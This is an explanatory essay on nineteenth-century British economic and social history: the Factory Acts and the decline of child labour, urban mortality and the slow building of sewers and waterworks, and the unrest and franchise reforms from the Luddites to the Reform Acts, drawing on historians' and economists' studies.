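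The 1844 act counted the hours of all protected workers from when the first child or young person started in the morning. It also barred children from working both before and after lunch on the same day, unless they worked only on alternate days. Parliament granted the ten-hour day in 1847, with help from landowners angry about the repeal of the Corn Laws. Owners responded by using false relays for women and teenagers, which a court ruled legal in 1850. Parliament closed this loophole later that year by fixing when these workers could start and finish, and extended the rule to children in 1853.

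Children in most other trades still had no protection. A royal commission had described their conditions in 1842–43, but apart from a law on mines in 1842 and a few acts for trades close to textiles, Parliament did little about them until 1864. In 1867 it extended the rules to most large workplaces and put local authorities in charge of small workshops. According to Hutchins and Harrison, these authorities failed to inspect the workshops, and the factory inspectors took over in 1871. The *Factory and Workshop Act 1878* combined the earlier laws into one.

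The response lag for textile mills was about fifty years, from the Manchester magistrates' intervention in 1784 to the first serious enforcement around 1836. It was still about twenty years if measured from 1816, when a Commons committee first took evidence on children in the mills. For small workshops, the lag was 28 years, from the 1843 report to 1871, when inspectors took over. The later reformers had the advantage of an existing inspectorate and tested rules.

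### Four inspectors for about 3,000 mills

The first four inspectors had to cover about 3,000 textile mills, roughly 750 each. They could enter a mill at any hour while it was running, question anyone there under oath, issue binding regulations and try offenders themselves. Their assistants had much less power and could visit the schoolroom and the counting-house, but not the rooms where the manufacturing was done. Parliament later introduced salaried inspectors in other fields, following the same model.

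The inspectors also had to make sure children under 13 went to school, although Parliament provided no money for schools. Enforcement started slowly, in part because the law took effect in stages. The nine-hour limit applied to children under 11 from early 1834, under 12 from early 1835 and under 13 from early 1836.

Fines ranged from £1 to £20 for each offence, and could be lower if the offence was not deliberate. A parent could be fined £1. If an owner had a one in ten chance of a £5 fine, breaking the law would cost him ten shillings on average, or two and a half weeks' pay for a child earning four shillings a week. Tuttle finds it fairly convincing that such small fines, loosely enforced, did little to deter owners or parents.

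Historians disagree about how weak enforcement was. A. E. Peacock argued in 1984 that the inspectors prosecuted successfully, because magistrates convicted in most of their cases. Peter Bartrip and Paul Fenn, who studied the inspectorate's work on safety between 1844 and 1864, put more emphasis on how few inspectors there were and how selectively they prosecuted. Conviction rates cannot settle the question, since inspectors chose their cases and had good reason to drop weak ones.

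The number of children at work is a better test. Nardinelli's *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) notes that the inspectors began to enforce the law only after the factory returns of 1835. The number of children in textile mills then fell from 56,000 to 33,000, and their share of the workforce from 15.9% to 7.9%, according to Nardinelli's figures as reported in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Factory Acts*. Machines or wages are unlikely to have changed enough within about three years to halve the share.

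Some of the recorded fall may reflect false ages. Owners could work a 13-year-old for 12 hours a day, so they and the parents had a strong reason to pass off younger children as 13. But the memoirs Humphries studied suggest that the law also had a real effect. Employers turned away or dismissed under-age children often enough that she thinks historians have been too sceptical about regulation. Some of these children were upset at losing their wages, while others believed the law had saved them from physical collapse.

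### Did large mills want the law?

In 1977 the economist Howard Marvel argued that the 1833 act served the owners of large steam-powered mills by putting heavier costs on their smaller, water-powered rivals. Water mills slowed or stopped in droughts and floods, and their owners made up for lost time with very long days when the river returned to normal. Limits on hours made this difficult, while a steam mill could run for the same 12 hours every day. If the law forced water mills to produce less, the price of yarn would rise, and steam mill owners could gain more from the higher price than they lost by obeying the law.

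Water mills also relied more on children. Nardinelli found that in 1835 children's share of the workforce was 50–200% higher in water mills than in steam mills. Using the low end of that range, he estimates that children made up 21% of workers in water mills and 14% in steam mills.

The act is partly at odds with Marvel's argument, because it made allowances for water mills. They could make up three hours of lost time a week, within six months of losing it, and could start earlier and finish later than other mills. Legislators who wanted to cripple water mills are unlikely to have included these terms. But three hours a week did little to make up for a long drought, so the act may still have hurt water mills more than other mills.

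Even if steam mill owners gained from the act, that does not show they were behind it. Those who supported it may have preferred it to the ten-hour bill, which would have shortened the adults' day too. Marvel's theory also does little to explain the laws of 1844 and 1847, which limited hours in steam mills when water power was already a minor rival.

Adult workers had an interest in these laws too. Doepke and Zilibotti (2005) argue in *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* that workers who compete with children for jobs will support a ban unless their own children bring in a large part of the family's income. In their model, new technology that rewards skill leads parents to have fewer children, which makes a ban more popular. The model fits the ten-hours campaign, which drew much of its strength from workers' committees in the textile towns. But Doepke and Zilibotti designed the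 model to reproduce features of British history, so the fit is only weak evidence for it.

### What ended child labour?

Nardinelli thinks technology and rising incomes were already reducing child labour, and that the law only sped up the decline. Steam mills used fewer children than the water mills they replaced, and owners were adopting the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that needed less work by hand. Parents with higher wages could also afford to keep their children at home. Galbi likewise found that children's share of the cotton-mill workforce fell significantly before any effective law existed, though he attributes much of the decline to the growing supply of experienced adults.

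Their evidence is good for the years before 1835, but the theory fits the following decades less well. Tuttle cites figures that the historian S. J. Chapman compiled from the inspectors' returns. In these figures, children under 13 made up 13.4% of mill workers in 1835, 4.7% in 1838 and 4.6% in 1850, but 10.4% in 1869. Real wages were rising for most of this time, and mills were adding steam engines and self-acting mules, so on Nardinelli's account the share of children should have kept falling.

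The 1844 act probably helped to cause the rise, which also seems to count against crediting the law. The act lowered the minimum age from nine to eight, and half-time work gave owners a clear legal way to employ young children. But a child in 1869 usually worked six and a half hours a day, compared with 12 or more before 1833. So although there were almost as many children per hundred mill workers in 1869 as in 1835, they did less than half as much work.

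Charles Booth's census figures, which Tuttle also reports, cover a wider group, all workers under 15:

| Year | Textiles and dyeing | Mining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1851 | 241,500 | 38,700 |
| 1861 | 196,400 | 45,600 |
| 1871 | 198,300 | 44,000 |
| 1881 | 141,500 | 30,900 |

The number of children working in textiles fell by 19% in the 1850s, when Parliament made few major changes to the law for children, so new legislation was not the only cause of the decline. The number barely changed in the 1860s, then fell by 29% in the 1870s. An act of 1874 raised the minimum age in textile mills to ten. Nardinelli points out that many children started work early that year, because the new limit did not apply to those already employed. Families evidently expected the government to enforce the limit.

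Parliament was also making school compulsory. The Education Act of 1870 set up elected school boards wherever there were too few schools, and allowed them to require attendance. An act of 1876 barred most children under ten from working, and in 1880 schooling became compulsory for children aged five to ten throughout England and Wales. School attendance was easier to check than working hours. A factory inspector had to find each workplace and work out how long each child had been there, while an attendance officer could start from a list of the district's children and look for the absent ones, whatever job they were doing.

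Tuttle thinks these laws came too late to explain the decline of child labour. They did come too late to explain the decline in cotton before 1850, but the largest fall in Booth's figures came in the 1870s, when compulsion began. Wages also rose that decade, and the census may exaggerate the fall, because [employers had more reason to hide children] once they feared prosecution.

The memoirs Humphries studied suggest that both incomes and schooling laws mattered. Boys born between 1851 and 1878 started work more than a year later than those born in the previous thirty years, and many of them turned ten before any school board could compel them to attend. Girls born between 1879 and 1892, who grew up under compulsory schooling, started work almost two years later than the group before them and had three more years of school. Only 41 women's accounts cover this group, and Humphries has no matching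 figures for boys.

Cost mattered too, especially for girls. Among those born before 1879, girls with a free school nearby had about two and a half more years of schooling than other girls, after allowing for differences in family circumstances. The effect for boys was smaller and less certain. Most state elementary schools charged fees until 1891, so for twenty years Parliament required poor families to give up a child's wages and often to pay for school as well.

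Half-time work in the mills continued after all these laws. Parliament raised the minimum age for it to 11 in 1891 and to 12 in 1901, and abolished it in the Education Act of 1918.

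## Why did industrial towns become so deadly, and what delayed clean water and sewers?

Many children in the industrial towns died before they were old enough for a Factory Act to protect them. Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, calculated death rates for 1838–44, the first years of civil registration. In Liverpool, 236 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday, and 301 of every 1,000 who survived that year died before their fifth. Almost half the city's children therefore died before they were five, compared with about one in six in a mainly rural part of Devon around Crediton and Barnstaple. Registrars missed some of Liverpool's births, which inflates the rate for babies but hardly affects the rate for older children.

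### How a crowded town spread disease

Towns grew mainly because people moved in from the countryside, faster than anyone laid drains. Builders and landlords packed the newcomers into small courts, back-to-back houses and cellars, where several households often shared one privy. Many of these were midden privies, in which waste lay for months in a pit close to the houses. The waste seeped into wells, and flies carried it to food. Where towns had sewers, these usually emptied into rivers that people downstream drank from.

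Diseases carried in human waste spread by different routes. *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline* (Aidt, Davenport and Gray, 2022) reproduces figures on past outbreaks collected by the biologist Paul Ewald. Classical cholera killed about 16% of the people who caught it, and 83% of its outbreaks came from water. For typhoid, the figures were about 6% and 74%. The milder infections that cause most diarrhoea killed fewer than one in a thousand, mainly the very young and the old, and usually passed from person to person. Clean water could therefore stop cholera and typhoid, but it did much less for a baby in a house with a midden outside and no way to keep hands and food clean.

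Crowding also spread measles, scarlet fever and tuberculosis, which have little to do with sewage. Epidemics were more frequent in large towns, so children there caught these diseases younger, when they were more likely to die. Davenport's figures for the 1860s show that deaths at ages one to four rose steadily with population density. Infant deaths also rose but levelled off at a fairly low density, so babies in small towns were in nearly as much danger as those in large towns.

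### How deadly were the towns?

Szreter and his fellow historian Graham Mooney produced the best-known estimates of life expectancy in the large towns. The table gives their figures from 1851 onwards, Davenport's for 1838–44, and rounded national figures for comparison.

| Life expectancy at birth, in years | 1838–44 | 1851–60 | 1861–70 | 1871–80 | 1881–90 | 1891–1900 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
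| Liverpool | 27 | 27 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Manchester | 28 | 30 | 29 | 32 | 35 | 36 |
| Bristol | 33 | 35 | 36 | 37 | 39 | 43 |
| Sheffield | 35 | 34 | 33 | 35 | 38 | 39 |
| Birmingham | 36 | 35 | 35 | 37 | 39 | 38 |
| Average of seven large towns | 33 | 33 | 33 | 35 | 37 | 39 |
| England and Wales | 41 | 41 | 41 | 43 | 45 | 46 |

Deaths in early childhood pulled life expectancy down to 27, but people who reached 20 could expect to live several more decades.

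Szreter and Mooney also argued that the 1830s and 1840s were a special crisis, in which life expectancy in towns of over 100,000 people fell to 29 or 30. Davenport challenges this. Their figure for the 1830s came from Glasgow alone, and their figure for the 1840s came from official life tables for Liverpool and Manchester. The Liverpool table used only one year of deaths, and the Manchester table left out the district's rural edge, which later figures for the city include. Using seven years of deaths and the same boundaries throughout, Davenport finds no improvement between the early 1840s and the 1860s, and so no sign that the earlier decades were unusually bad. She has no figures for large English towns before 1838, so life expectancy there could still have fallen between the 1820s and the 1830s.

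Deaths of young children rose around the 1830s in villages as well as factory towns. They also rose in Paris, in Marseilles and later in Stockholm, which was barely growing. Davenport attributes much of the rise to scarlet fever, which appears to have become more lethal around 1830 and milder again after 1870. It caused 14.8% of deaths at ages one to four in England and Wales in the 1860s and 3.6% in the 1880s.

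This is a good explanation for why progress stalled for forty years, but not for the gap between town and country. In Manchester, scarlet fever caused only about 7% of deaths at ages one to four between 1830 and 1844, while children of that age were dying there at three times the rate of those in rural Devon.

Industrial towns were healthier than the cities of a century earlier. In mid-eighteenth-century London, 30 to 40 percent of babies died in their first year, and one historian estimates life expectancy there at 18 to 22 years. *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870* describes large gains in survival during the industrial revolution, especially for infants and for migrants from the countryside. Deadly towns therefore existed before industrialization, but industrialization put far more people in them while the improvement in urban health was coming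 to a halt.

### Cholera, Chadwick and the wrong theory

Cholera reached Sunderland in the autumn of 1831 and had killed about 32,000 people in Britain by the end of 1832. The government set up local boards of health, then let them lapse when the epidemic ended. Cholera returned in 1848–49, 1854 and 1866. Over the century it killed far fewer people than everyday infections, but it could kill a healthy adult within hours, and the better-off feared it.

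In *Cholera as a ‘sanitary test’ of British cities, 1831–1866*, Davenport, Satchell and Shaw-Taylor (2019) used differences in cholera deaths to judge how well towns kept sewage out of their water, and concluded that manufacturing towns were at no special risk. In 1849 cholera killed more than five in every 1,000 inhabitants of Hull, Leeds, Liverpool, Wolverhampton and London, but few people in most textile towns and hardly anyone in Birmingham, which had good water from deep wells.

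Edwin Chadwick, the civil servant who had largely designed the harsh Poor Law of 1834, took up public health because of the cost of poor relief. Spending kept rising in many places after the reform, and he decided that disease was leaving people unable to support themselves. His *Report on the Sanitary Condition of the Labouring Population* (1842) collected evidence from doctors and Poor Law officials across the country. Its most famous figures were the average ages at death of labourers and their families, which were 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland.

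These averages are misleading because they depend on how young a town's population is as well as how healthy it is. If half of all children in a town die at the age of one and the other half live to 61, life expectancy is 31. But if births have doubled over the past sixty years, from 100 a year to 200, then 100 infants die this year, along with the 50 survivors of the earlier births. The average age at death is then 21, although nobody's chances of survival have changed. Manchester was growing fast and full of young families, so Chadwick's method made it look even worse than it was.

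Officials knew at the time that the average age at death was a poor measure of life expectancy. A review from the 1840s, *First and Second Reports of the Commissioners*, quotes the Registrar-General explaining that life expectancy in England in 1841 was 41 years, while the average age at death was 29. It also gives death rates, which are a better guide. One person in 46 died each year in England as a whole, one in 37 in Birmingham and one in 29 in Liverpool. Chadwick was therefore right that the large towns were much deadlier, though his averages exaggerated the difference.

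Like most people at the time, Chadwick wrongly believed that the smell of rotting matter caused disease. He therefore recommended a constant supply of clean water to every house, regular street cleaning, and sewers to carry waste out of town. Clean water and sewers were what was needed against cholera and typhoid. But someone who thinks the smell is the danger will be content to move sewage out of the streets and into a river. In the late 1840s London's sewer commissioners, including Chadwick, flushed the sewers into the Thames, from which several companies drew the city's drinking water.

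The London doctor John Snow argued in 1849 that people caught cholera by swallowing contaminated water. In 1854 he compared houses in the same streets of south London that bought water from different companies. In the first weeks of that year's epidemic, 315 people died per 10,000 houses supplied by the Southwark and Vauxhall company, which drew its water from the dirtiest stretch of the Thames. The figure was 37 for houses supplied by the Lambeth company, which had moved its intake upstream. This was excellent evidence because neighbours with different suppliers lived in otherwise similar conditions, but most officials did not accept it until after the epidemic of 1866.

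### Who would pay?

Chadwick wanted to compel every large town to build waterworks and sewers. The Public Health Act of 1848 set up a General Board of Health in London, with Chadwick as a member, but gave it limited powers. It could impose a local board of health only where more than 23 in every 1,000 people died each year. Elsewhere, a tenth of the ratepayers had to ask for one. The act did not cover London.

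Many property owners objected even to this much interference. The money had to come from the rates, a local property tax. The owner of a few cottages paid more when the rates rose, while his tenants got most of the benefit. Wealthier residents could protect their families more cheaply by moving to a suburb. Szreter adds that the new towns were societies of strangers, divided by religion and income, in which few ratepayers trusted a council to spend large sums well. Opponents campaigned for "local self-government" and drove Chadwick from office in 1854. Parliament abolished the General Board in 1858 and passed its duties to other departments.

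Ratepayers could also resist by voting, because they elected the councils. From 1835, every male head of household who paid rates could in principle vote in municipal elections, but many poor men could not because they moved too often to meet the residence rule or because their landlords paid the rates for them. Reforms between 1869 and 1878 shortened the required period of residence, secured the vote for tenants whose landlords paid the rates, and extended it to women who headed households.

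Economists disagree about how these new voters affected spending. Aidt, Daunton and Dutta (2010), in *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise*, compared municipal boroughs in 1868, 1871 and 1886. They found that spending on sanitation and similar services fell as the franchise widened from a low level, then rose again once it was wide. The 2008 version, which covers 75 boroughs, attributes the fall to middle-class taxpayers who had joined the electorate and did not want to pay for cleaning up the poorer districts. The rich men who had run the towns under a narrow franchise had been more willing to pay.

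Chapman, in *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England*, found the reverse. He used 4,810 annual observations from 150 towns between 1867 and 1900. He allowed for lasting differences between towns, national trends, population growth and crowding, and did not assume a particular shape for the relationship between the franchise and spending. Spending was highest where about half of adult men could vote. In towns with a wider franchise, it was lower by up to about 25% of the median town's spending per head, and tax receipts were lower by up to about 15%.

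In a second test, Chapman looked at the reforms of 1869–78, which Parliament imposed on every town. Taxes and spending grew more slowly in towns where the reforms raised the share of poor voters than in other towns. He explains that a family short of food had good reason to prefer a few more shillings a year to a better sewer.

Chapman attributes the disagreement to his larger dataset, and his evidence is stronger. With only three years of data, the timing of a few big projects can easily look like an effect of the franchise. His method still relies on the assumption that, after his adjustments, the width of a town's franchise was unrelated to how much its people wanted to spend. The two papers agree that giving more taxpayers the vote could lead councils to spend less, but they disagree about which taxpayers were responsible.

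Linking the right to vote to paying local tax may itself have encouraged councils to spend less. In research on London, Aidt and a co-author found that councils elected by taxpayers cut taxes in election years, while councils elected by all adult residents raised capital spending before elections.

Szreter is more hopeful about working-class voters. In Birmingham in the 1870s, Joseph Chamberlain, a wealthy screw manufacturer, won elections on a programme of civic improvement. Nonconformist preachers supported him, and he organized his party ward by ward. He borrowed heavily so the town could buy its gas and water companies. Szreter thinks new working-class voters outnumbered the shopkeepers who had kept the rates (local property taxes) down. Chamberlain's success shows that such voters could support an expensive council, especially when gas profits kept the rates low. But Birmingham had unusual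 leaders, and Chapman's results suggest it was not typical.

However, the share of men who could vote cannot explain the whole delay. Before 1869, about half of adult men could vote in the median town. Chapman finds that spending was highest at about that share, yet most towns spent little. Something that changed for all towns at once must have mattered more, and the most likely candidates are compulsion and cheap loans.

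### The years of building

London's Metropolitan Board of Works, set up in 1855, had a plan by its engineer Joseph Bazalgette for large sewers parallel to the Thames, which would catch the city's sewage and release it miles downstream. Ministers and the board argued for two years about the cost and where the sewers should end. Then the hot summer of 1858 brought the Great Stink, when the smell of the river beside the Houses of Parliament became almost unbearable. Parliament acted within a few weeks, and by August it had given the board the power to borrow £3 million and build without further approval.

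Work on London's new sewers began in 1859. The main system opened in 1865, but parts of it took another ten years. Cholera returned in 1866 and killed more than 5,000 Londoners, mostly in the East End, where the new sewers were not yet working and a company had supplied unfiltered river water. This was London's last cholera epidemic. *Benefits of Sanitation*, a note from October 1881, estimates that at least 70,000 more Londoners would have died during the 1870s if the death rate had stayed at its average for the previous thirty years. It credits sanitation, but scarlet fever was also declining in those years, so the figure overstates the sewers' effect.

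Elsewhere, water often came before sewers. Liverpool, Manchester, Salford and Leeds took over their water supplies between 1848 and 1852, and Manchester built reservoirs in the Pennines. The historian John Hassan argues that these early schemes benefited industry most, because it needed clean, soft water.

Parliament made sanitation compulsory for local authorities in stages. An act of 1866 allowed central government to step in where a local authority neglected its sewers or water. The Public Health Act of 1872 gave every district outside London a sanitary authority, and the act of 1875 set out in a single law what these authorities had to do, including providing sewers and an adequate water supply. By 1880 there were 963 urban authorities (Harris and Hinde, 2018, *Sanitary Investment and the Decline of Urban Mortality in England and Wales*). The smallest had 197 inhabitants and the largest,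 Liverpool, had 493,405.

Central government also approved long loans at low interest, and the amount it approved rose from about £268,000 in 1871 to £4.4 million in 1877 and £7.3 million in 1893. These totals include projects unrelated to health and leave out borrowing that towns arranged through private acts, so they are a better guide to the trend than to the amount spent on pipes. Chapman's *Interest Rates, Sanitation Infrastructure, and Mortality Decline in Nineteenth-Century England and Wales* examines whether high borrowing costs had held towns back, and its evidence for the years after 1887 indicates that councils invested more when loans became cheaper.

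Thirty-three years passed between Chadwick's 1842 report and the act of 1875. Ignorance of the cause of disease probably accounts for only a small part of the delay, because Chadwick had already recommended water and sewers, though for the wrong reason. That ignorance still did some harm by making rivers seem a safe place for sewage and by giving opponents of spending a real scientific doubt to cite. The dispute over who should pay took up most of the time between 1848 and the early 1870s. Construction also took years. London needed about six years for its main sewers and sixteen for the whole system. Connecting individual houses took much longer, and many urban homes still had no flush toilet in 1911.

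### How many lives did water and sewers save?

National life expectancy rose from about 41 years in the early 1840s to about 53 shortly before the First World War, with most of the gain after 1870. Sanitary spending rose at the same time, but wages also rose and scarlet fever became less dangerous. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by asking whether death rates fell faster in the towns that invested more in sanitation.

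Chapman (2019), in *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline, 1861–1900*, gives the highest estimate. He measured investment by each town's outstanding debt and found that investment explains about 30% of the fall in urban deaths. This may be too low, because unhealthy towns had more reason to invest, which would hide some of the benefit. To get around this, he used earlier investment to predict later investment, and the share rose to as much as 60%.

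Harris and Hinde object that debt is a poor measure of sanitary work. It includes money for projects such as trams and gasworks, and it shrinks as a town repays its loans, even though the sewers remain. They instead compiled data on loans going back to 1817, sorted by purpose, and found no obvious link between borrowing for water or sewers and falling mortality in the places they studied. In a companion paper, *Mortality Decline by Cause in Urban and Rural England and Wales, 1851-1910*, they examined causes of death across 588 areas and found that death rates fell similarly in town and country. Villages had few sewers, so much of the decline must have had other causes. But they compared loans with mortality by eye in a few places, and that method could easily miss a moderate effect.

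Aidt, Davenport and Gray estimated the value of each town's sewers and waterworks from its yearly capital spending. They used death counts for the towns themselves, whereas earlier studies used registration districts that often included the surrounding countryside. In 11 of the largest towns outside London, sewers account for about 13% of the fall in the death rate between 1880 and 1909, and sewers and water together account for about 17%. Sewers had no measurable effect in towns that had invested little in water, which makes sense because flush toilets and sewers need a good water supply.

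For earlier years, Aidt, Davenport and Gray had data only for Leeds, Liverpool, Manchester and Salford. In those towns, investment in water explains about 39% of the fall in infant deaths between 1845 and 1884, and much less afterwards. This estimate is uncertain because the sample is so small. Still, the choice of years may explain much of their disagreement with Chapman. When they applied Chapman's debt measure to the 16 largest towns, it explained only about a tenth of the decline from 1871 to 1900, and the result was not statistically significant. Adding the 1860s raised the share to 35%. Either the first clean water supplies saved many more lives than later improvements, or the debt figures for the 1860s, which begin only in 1867, are unreliable.

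The estimate of 13% also has a weakness, because Aidt, Davenport and Gray could not detect any effect of sewers on deaths from diarrhoea or typhoid, the diseases that sewers should have reduced most. This may be because their typhoid figures did not match the towns' boundaries, but it could also be because something else that improved in the same towns produced the overall result. Their measure also leaves out the cheaper work of replacing midden privies with pails that the council emptied, so sanitary work as a whole may have done more than the sewers alone. A share of 60% still looks too high for the last decades of the century.

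Babies gained least from clean water and sewers. Birmingham's infant death rate was 187 per 1,000 in 1838–44 and 200 per 1,000 in the 1890s, after the town had bought its waterworks and spent heavily on sewers. A run of hot summers in the 1890s made diarrhoea worse everywhere, and unrecorded births distort the earlier figure. But infant deaths in the large towns did not begin a lasting fall until around 1900, almost sixty years after Chadwick's report.

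## Did industrialization cause the unrest, and did unrest win the vote?

Most families in the courts and cellars of Liverpool and Manchester had no say in who sat in Parliament. Before 1832 only about 12% of men could vote. Between 1811 and 1848, people without votes broke machines, held mass meetings and signed petitions on a scale that frightened ministers.

### Four waves of unrest

The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines, mostly at night, and signed threatening letters with the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. The attacks began in March 1811 among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire, who smashed around 1,000 knitting frames within about a year. They wanted employers to restore the old rates of pay, stop hiring untrained workers, and stop selling cheap stockings cut from wide pieces of cloth. In Yorkshire the attackers were croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with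 heavy shears and were losing work to machines that did the same job. In Lancashire a crowd burned down a power-loom mill at Westhoughton in April 1812.

The government sent about 12,000 troops to the disturbed counties, and Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men for murdering a mill owner, attacking a mill and stealing arms and money. The last big attack came in June 1816, when Luddites destroyed more than 50 lace machines at a factory in Loughborough.

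On 16 August 1819 about 60,000 people gathered in St Peter's Field, Manchester, to hear the radical speaker Henry Hunt call for parliamentary reform. They wanted votes for all men, and many also wanted Parliament to repeal the Corn Law of 1815, which kept out foreign wheat until the British price was very high. The magistrates ordered Hunt's arrest. Mounted volunteers and then regular cavalry rode into the crowd with sabres, killing up to 18 people and injuring more than 600. Newspapers called the attack Peterloo, after Waterloo. The government thanked the magistrates, and Hunt went to prison for two and a half years. In December Parliament passed the Six Acts, which restricted public meetings and taxed cheap political papers.

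In the Swing riots of 1830–31, farm labourers sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", burned barns and haystacks, broke threshing machines, and demanded higher wages. The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and grew to more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Magistrates in Norfolk urged farmers to raise wages and give up the machines, but the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, told magistrates not to make such concessions. Troops put down the riots, and judges passed 252 death sentences. The government commuted most of these, hanged 19 men, and transported nearly 500 to penal colonies in Australia.

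Chartism took its name from the People's Charter of 1838, which made six demands: votes for all men over 21, secret ballots, equal constituencies, annual elections, pay for MPs, and an end to the rule that MPs must own property. The first petition, in 1839, had 1.28 million signatures, and the House of Commons voted 235 to 46 against considering it. That November several thousand miners and ironworkers marched on Newport in Wales, where soldiers killed about 22 of them. A court sentenced the leaders to death, but the government transported them instead. The petition of 1842 had 3.3 million signatures, and the Commons rejected it by 287 to 49. A wave of strikes against wage cuts followed that summer, and some strikers vowed to stay out until the Charter became law. Courts imprisoned or transported hundreds of people. The third petition, in 1848, also failed.

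### Machines, bread and slumps

The best evidence that machines caused unrest comes from the Swing riots. Threshing, or beating grain out of its husks, provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine did it with about a fifth of the workers. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compared 9,674 parishes in England and Wales, using advertisements in 60 regional newspapers between 1800 and 1830 and official surveys of farming to locate threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without.

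This gap could be misleading, because farmers may have avoided machines where they feared trouble, or some other feature of a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected the use of machines but had no other connection with unrest, and chose soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines and half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830, when fewer farms had machines, soil type made no difference to unrest.

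Using soil in this way, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, whereas an ordinary comparison between parishes gives fewer than 0.4. The higher figure cannot apply to every machine. Parishes averaged 0.062 recorded machines and 0.31 riots, so at 6.5 riots per machine, machines would have caused 0.40 riots per parish, more than took place. By the lower figure, machines caused only about 7% of the riots, which is probably too low because most machines were missing from the records. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of these. The study is strong evidence that machines caused riots, but the share they caused remains very uncertain.

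Factories may even have reduced rural unrest. In the half of parishes nearest a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half, probably because labourers there could leave for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth treat these results as suggestive because they do not rely on the soil method.

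Machines explain less about the other episodes. The Yorkshire croppers were fighting new machines, but the Nottinghamshire knitters objected to how employers used the knitting frame, which was more than two hundred years old. Power looms were still rare in Lancashire in 1812. The Chartists and the crowd at Peterloo wanted the vote. Many of them were impoverished handloom weavers, but machines were only partly to blame for their poverty.

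Hunger and slumps match the dates of the unrest better. In 1812 a quarter of wheat (eight bushels) averaged 126 shillings, the highest yearly price of the century. The war with France had also closed export markets, and the United States was refusing British goods. Wheat cost only 39 shillings in 1835, a quiet year, and 71 in 1839, the year of the first Chartist petition. It was fairly cheap in 1842 and 1848, at 57 and 51 shillings, but slumps had put many people in the textile towns out of work.

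Food prices also mattered in the revolutions that spread across Europe in 1848. Berger and Spoerer, in *Economic Crises and the European Revolutions of 1848*, studied 27 countries and concluded that economic misery was the main trigger. Their central finding, quoted in Bengtsson (2014), is that grain prices had jumped between 1845 and 1847 in 20 of the 21 states with revolutionary turmoil, but in only one of the six without a revolution, Norway. Many of the countries that revolted had little mechanized industry, so industry was clearly not necessary for a revolt. The link between grain prices and revolution is less decisive than it looks, because news of the revolution in Paris encouraged people elsewhere to rise, so the 21 outbreaks were not independent.

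Slumps are only partly a rival explanation to industrialization. When an export market closed, Lancashire suffered badly because so many of its people now depended on wages from cotton, but a failed harvest would have made bread expensive in any century. Voth drew a similar distinction in an interview with the American Economic Association, comparing the Swing riots to a wildfire. Someone will always throw a match, he said, and the question is why the forest is dry. In 1830 the triggers included a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Mechanization helped create the conditions for unrest, but so did enclosure and the return of soldiers from the wars.

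### The Reform Acts

Parliament widened the franchise in five main steps:

| Act | Who gained the vote | Share of adult men who could vote afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1832 | Men occupying town property worth £10 a year; larger tenant farmers in the counties | About 20% |
| 1867 | Most male householders in towns, and some lodgers | About a third |
| 1884 | Male householders and lodgers in the counties, on the same terms | About 60% |
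| 1918 | Almost all men over 21, and most women over 30 | Nearly all |
| 1928 | Women from 21, on the same terms as men | Nearly all |

The figure for 1832 is Szreter's, and other estimates are a little lower. The 1832 act also took seats from tiny boroughs and gave them to the counties and industrial towns such as Manchester and Birmingham.

That act nearly failed several times. The Tories, who opposed reform, lost office in November 1830 after governing for more than twenty years. Earl Grey then formed a government of Whigs, the rival group of landowners and their allies, who favoured limited reform. In March 1831 the Commons approved the bill in principle by 302 votes to 301. Grey called an election, which became almost a referendum on reform and gave him a solid majority. The House of Lords rejected the bill that autumn, and crowds rioted in Bristol, Nottingham and Derby. In May 1832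 Grey resigned, and there was unrest across the industrial towns. King William IV then promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill, and the Tory lords gave way rather than lose their majority.

### Why would people with power share it?

People who control a government have little obvious reason to give their opponents the vote. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that they did so to prevent revolution. In its model, the poor are a majority but can rebel successfully only in certain years, when they are well organized or the state is weak. The rich can offer them money in those years, but the poor know that the payments will probably stop when the danger passes, whereas voting rights are hard to take back.

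For example, suppose that a poor family would gain £10 a year if the rich paid as much tax as the economy could bear. A revolution would bring the family only £6 a year, because fighting destroys property, but it would do so permanently. Dangerous years come once in ten, this is one of them, and everyone looks twenty years ahead:

| Outcome | What the family expects over twenty years |
| --- | --- |
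| Revolution | 20 × £6 = £120 |
| Payments in dangerous years only | £10 now + 19 × 0.1 × £10 = £29 |
| The vote | 20 × £10 = £200 |

The rich could promise £10 every year, which would be worth £200 if the family believed it. But in a quiet year the rich have no reason to pay, so the family values the promise at £29 and prefers revolution. The vote prevents a revolution because the poor can then set taxes themselves, even in quiet years.

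If six years in ten were dangerous, the payments would be worth £124, enough to keep the peace. A working class that is always well organized may therefore get money instead of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

Their main model leaves out repression, which British governments used in all four episodes, but it is easy to add. Suppose that, for each poor family, granting the vote would cost the rich £200, a successful revolution £1,000, and repression £50. Repression may fail, so its expected cost is £50 plus £1,000 times the chance of failure. That is cheaper than granting the vote if the chance of failure is below 15%. Further uprisings would raise the cost of repression, but a government with reliable troops will often choose it.

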